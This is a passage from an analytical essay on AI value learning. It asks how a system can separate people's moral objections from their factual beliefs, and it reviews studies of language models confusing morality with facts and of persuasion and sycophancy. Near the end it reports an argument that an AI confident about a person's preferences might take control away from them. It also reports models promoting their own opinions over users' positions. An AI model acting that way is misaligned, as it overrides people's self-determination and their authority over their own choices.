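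*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used ordinary conversation instead. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, and a language model then mapped the topics they had discussed and how they felt about them. It also predicted their answers to a standard questionnaire covering 19 values. The predictions matched people's answers moderately well, but overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. After a two-hour interview about the results, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

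Yun and colleagues distinguish values (what people think is important) from beliefs about what is true. But they checked the model's description of each person against that person's own account, and a rationalisation would pass this check. If Irene sincerely thinks she opposes surrogacy for the children's sake, she will recognise herself in a map that includes this reason. Some participants did object that the system relied too heavily on what they happened to mention.

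None of these tests checks whether a stated reason produced the verdict. To do that, researchers would have to change the fact the reason relies on and see whether the person's verdict changes as much as the reason implies.

### Do language models confuse facts with values?

A value learner also needs its own estimate of the facts to identify which of Irene's beliefs are mistaken. Many value learners are built on language models, which learn from human writing and may have picked up the human tendency to judge wrong acts to be harmful. If so, a model might not flag Irene's estimate as mistaken.

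Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether the moral content of a sentence affects how models rate the economic value of an object in it. They described 17 good and bad acts, each with four background objects of different prices. For example, the narrator notices a nurse's Casio watch while donating a kidney, or sells fake cancer medicine next to an IKEA clock. The objects' prices were almost unrelated to how good the acts were, so a model that rated only the objects should have given ratings that were also unrelated to morality. The table shows how closely several models' economic ratings followed the objects' real prices and people's moral ratings of the acts.

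| Model | Correlation with moral ratings | Correlation with price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Part of this effect may come from how the question was worded. Cho and colleagues asked the models to rate the economic value of each sentence, so a model may have rated the kidney donation instead of the watch. They also compared the economic ratings with shop prices rather than with people's answers to the same question, and people might have made the same mistake. Their evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. They identified a pattern of activity that represented moral value and reversed it while the model rated economic value. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the correlation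 between the model's ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral information had been interfering with the ratings.

Several models also gave grammatical sentences lower marks for grammar when the sentences described bad acts. Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 out of 10 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water projects. Cho and colleagues did not find this confusion in the answers of large closed models, whose developers keep the inner workings private.

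Training may introduce some of these effects. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave models 80 stories like Knobe's chairman story and asked them to rate how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. They compared each model's ratings before and after fine-tuning, the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and give answers people like.

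| Model | Harmful minus helpful, before fine-tuning | Harmful minus helpful, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |

In an earlier study of 22 people, the difference was 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues almost eliminated the effect by replacing one layer's activity in the fine-tuned model with activity from the original model. They conclude that fine-tuning creates the bias. But models that haven't learned to follow instructions may give similar ratings to every story because they hardly respond to the question. And if people who call a harmful side effect intentional are mostly using the word differently, rather than mistaken about what the chairman knew, the models may be too.

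Moral wording can also change what models choose. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) reports tests in which models decided which of two patients should receive treatment. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 all shifted further towards one patient when information about race came in moralised language than when it came in neutral language. For information about who was caring for a relative, GPT-5.2 responded about equally to both wordings. As with Alice's bet, these choices don't show whether the models changed their estimates of how much each patient would benefit or only how much they counted other considerations.

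Some evidence points the other way. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning using language models with no assigned personality, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. Models may therefore associate badness with low value without defending a conclusion as people do, which would make their mistakes easier to correct.

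Emotional prompts can distort a model's decisions too. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen3 model normally accepted gambles when the average payoff favoured doing so. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, as if even a high stated chance of winning were low. The model was told the correct probability, so its refusals may reflect how it used the figure more than what it believed.

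None of these studies tested whether models change their estimate of how likely an act is to do harm when only its morality changes, which is the most relevant question. Researchers could give models the different versions of the story about Joe in the lift, state the infection rate in his building, and ask for the probability that he catches COVID-19.

### Asking about a world without harm

The most direct way to find out whether Irene has another objection is to ask her, "Would you still object if there were no harm?" This sets p to 0 in the formula, so her answer should be d. An answer of −2.4 would show that harm was only a small part of her objection.

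The question works only if she can imagine that there is no harm. Many of the students who read about Julie and Mark could not believe the story's assurances. Suppose another woman, Petra, objects to surrogacy only because of harm, with a weight of 5. If she tries to imagine no harm but still feels there is a 0.4 chance of it, she will answer −2, and the learner will wrongly conclude that she has a strong objection apart from harm. The learner should also ask Petra how likely she thinks harm is in the imagined case. It should ask about other harms too, because she may still worry about the women who carry the children.

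On some subjects, people can say fairly well whether their view depends on a particular factual belief. Some Californians said that their view of the death penalty didn't depend on whether it deters crime, and later polls roughly confirmed this.

Varying the facts requires less imagination from people. The learner can describe several surrogacy programmes with different records of harm and ask Irene to rate each one. If she gives −3 when the chance of harm is 0.6 and −2.5 when it is 0.1, then w is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and d is −2.4. But a small error in her ratings can change these estimates considerably. If she answers −2 to the second question instead, the learner will calculate a weight of 2 and an objection of −1.8. More cases, with larger differences in harm, would make the estimates more reliable. The learner could also keep the harm constant and vary something else, such as whether the woman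 is paid, which is the same idea as swapping the colours of the cubes.

### Correcting the fact and asking again

A learner could instead show Irene the research and then ask for her verdict again. This tests her response to a real change in belief, but only if her belief changes, so the learner also has to ask about p again. If she still says 0.6, the learner can't infer from an unchanged verdict how much weight she gives to harm.

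Even if she accepts the new figure, more than one explanation may fit her verdict. A verdict of −2.5 at a 0.1 chance of harm suggests an objection of −2.4 and a weight of 1. But she could also have no other objection and now give harm a weight of 25. Similarly, some people may tolerate less welfare use after learning that immigrants use less than they thought. Asking her about a case with no harm would distinguish the two explanations, because she would answer −2.4 under the first and 0 under the second.

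Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study the related problem of inferring what someone wants while that person is still learning how to get it. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other settings no guarantee is possible. In their setting the person's goals stay fixed, whereas Irene's values may change while she reads.

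The conversation may also change her answers. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to language models with a built-in moral leaning. People whose model treated acts as right or wrong in themselves moved toward that view, and this shift was associated with less support for legal abortion and assisted dying. They also became less willing to vote for the death penalty. An interviewer with such a leaning could strengthen the objection it is meant to measure.

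People who distrust the interviewer may resist the correction. According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who first read that ChatGPT might be politically biased changed their minds less after talking to it. In the transcripts, they seemed to be arguing for their own side rather than losing interest or dismissing what it said. A learner that treated this distrust as a deep moral conviction would overestimate d.

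### Keeping more than one explanation

One answer rarely shows which explanation is right, so the learner can keep several and update their probabilities, as the restaurant program does. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that Irene objects only to the harm (d = 0, w = 5) and that she objects mostly to something else (d = −2.4, w = 1). It asks her to rate a programme with a 0.1 chance of harm. The first explanation predicts −0.5 and the second −2.5. She answers −2. If people's ratings vary randomly around their real view with a standard deviation of one point, the second explanation is now about 73% likely.

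Until then, the learner would do better to ask another question, or to choose something acceptable under both explanations, than to average the two predictions. The average is −1.5, and neither explanation predicts that she would give that rating.

This method fails if the right explanation isn't on the list. A learner that considers only different weights on harm will treat Irene's remaining opposition as random error. The list should also include explanations in which her objection has raised her estimate of harm, so the learner can't assume, as the restaurant program does, that values and beliefs are independent. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because her answers are also behaviour. The questions help only if the learner assumes that people can answer them roughly correctly. This is much weaker than assuming that people always know why they hold their views, and researchers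 can check it by seeing whether people's answers predict what they do when their beliefs really change.

### Taking people at their word

All these checks start from some doubt about what people say, but that doubt shouldn't go too far. People are often sincere about their reasons, and some reasons do have the effect they imply, as may have happened with the Nebraska conservatives. Even a reason that began as a rationalisation can come to have that effect. A learner that always looked for a hidden motive would misread these people and have little evidence to correct the mistake, because it would discount their explanations.

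Doubting someone's reason can also be disrespectful. When Irene says that surrogacy harms children, she is making a claim that other people can check and answer. If an AI replies that she is really just uneasy, it treats her argument as a symptom instead of answering it. She may also have chosen her reason carefully. A religious woman might think surrogacy is sinful but mention only the harm to children, because she wants to offer her neighbours a reason they can share. The AI would be wrong to set her d to 0, but it would also be wrong to treat her as confused.

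Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an AI is sure it knows what a person wants and that the person is bad at getting it, taking control away from the person may be the best way to serve that person's preferences. They add that their formal model doesn't yet include self-determination, which most people would object to losing.

Accepting whatever people say also has drawbacks. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) notes that a model that simply adopts the user's position makes the user more confident without testing the position. Promoting the model's own opinion instead is a form of paternalism. In the paper's experiment, users who already leaned to one side asked six language models for help with 220 contested questions. When the users were facing the decision themselves, all six models moved towards promoting their own opinions, though by very different amounts.

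How thoroughly the AI should check a person's stated reason depends on what it will do with the answer. If it is only choosing which articles on surrogacy to show Irene, it can accept her reason without checking, because she can ignore the articles. If it is advising a legislature on what voters would accept once they knew the facts, it should find out whether they would still object if there were no harm. It can ask Irene openly, "You gave harm as your reason, but you also objected to the programme with almost no harm. Is there something else?" She might mention payment, her faith, or a harm that the AI hadn't considered.
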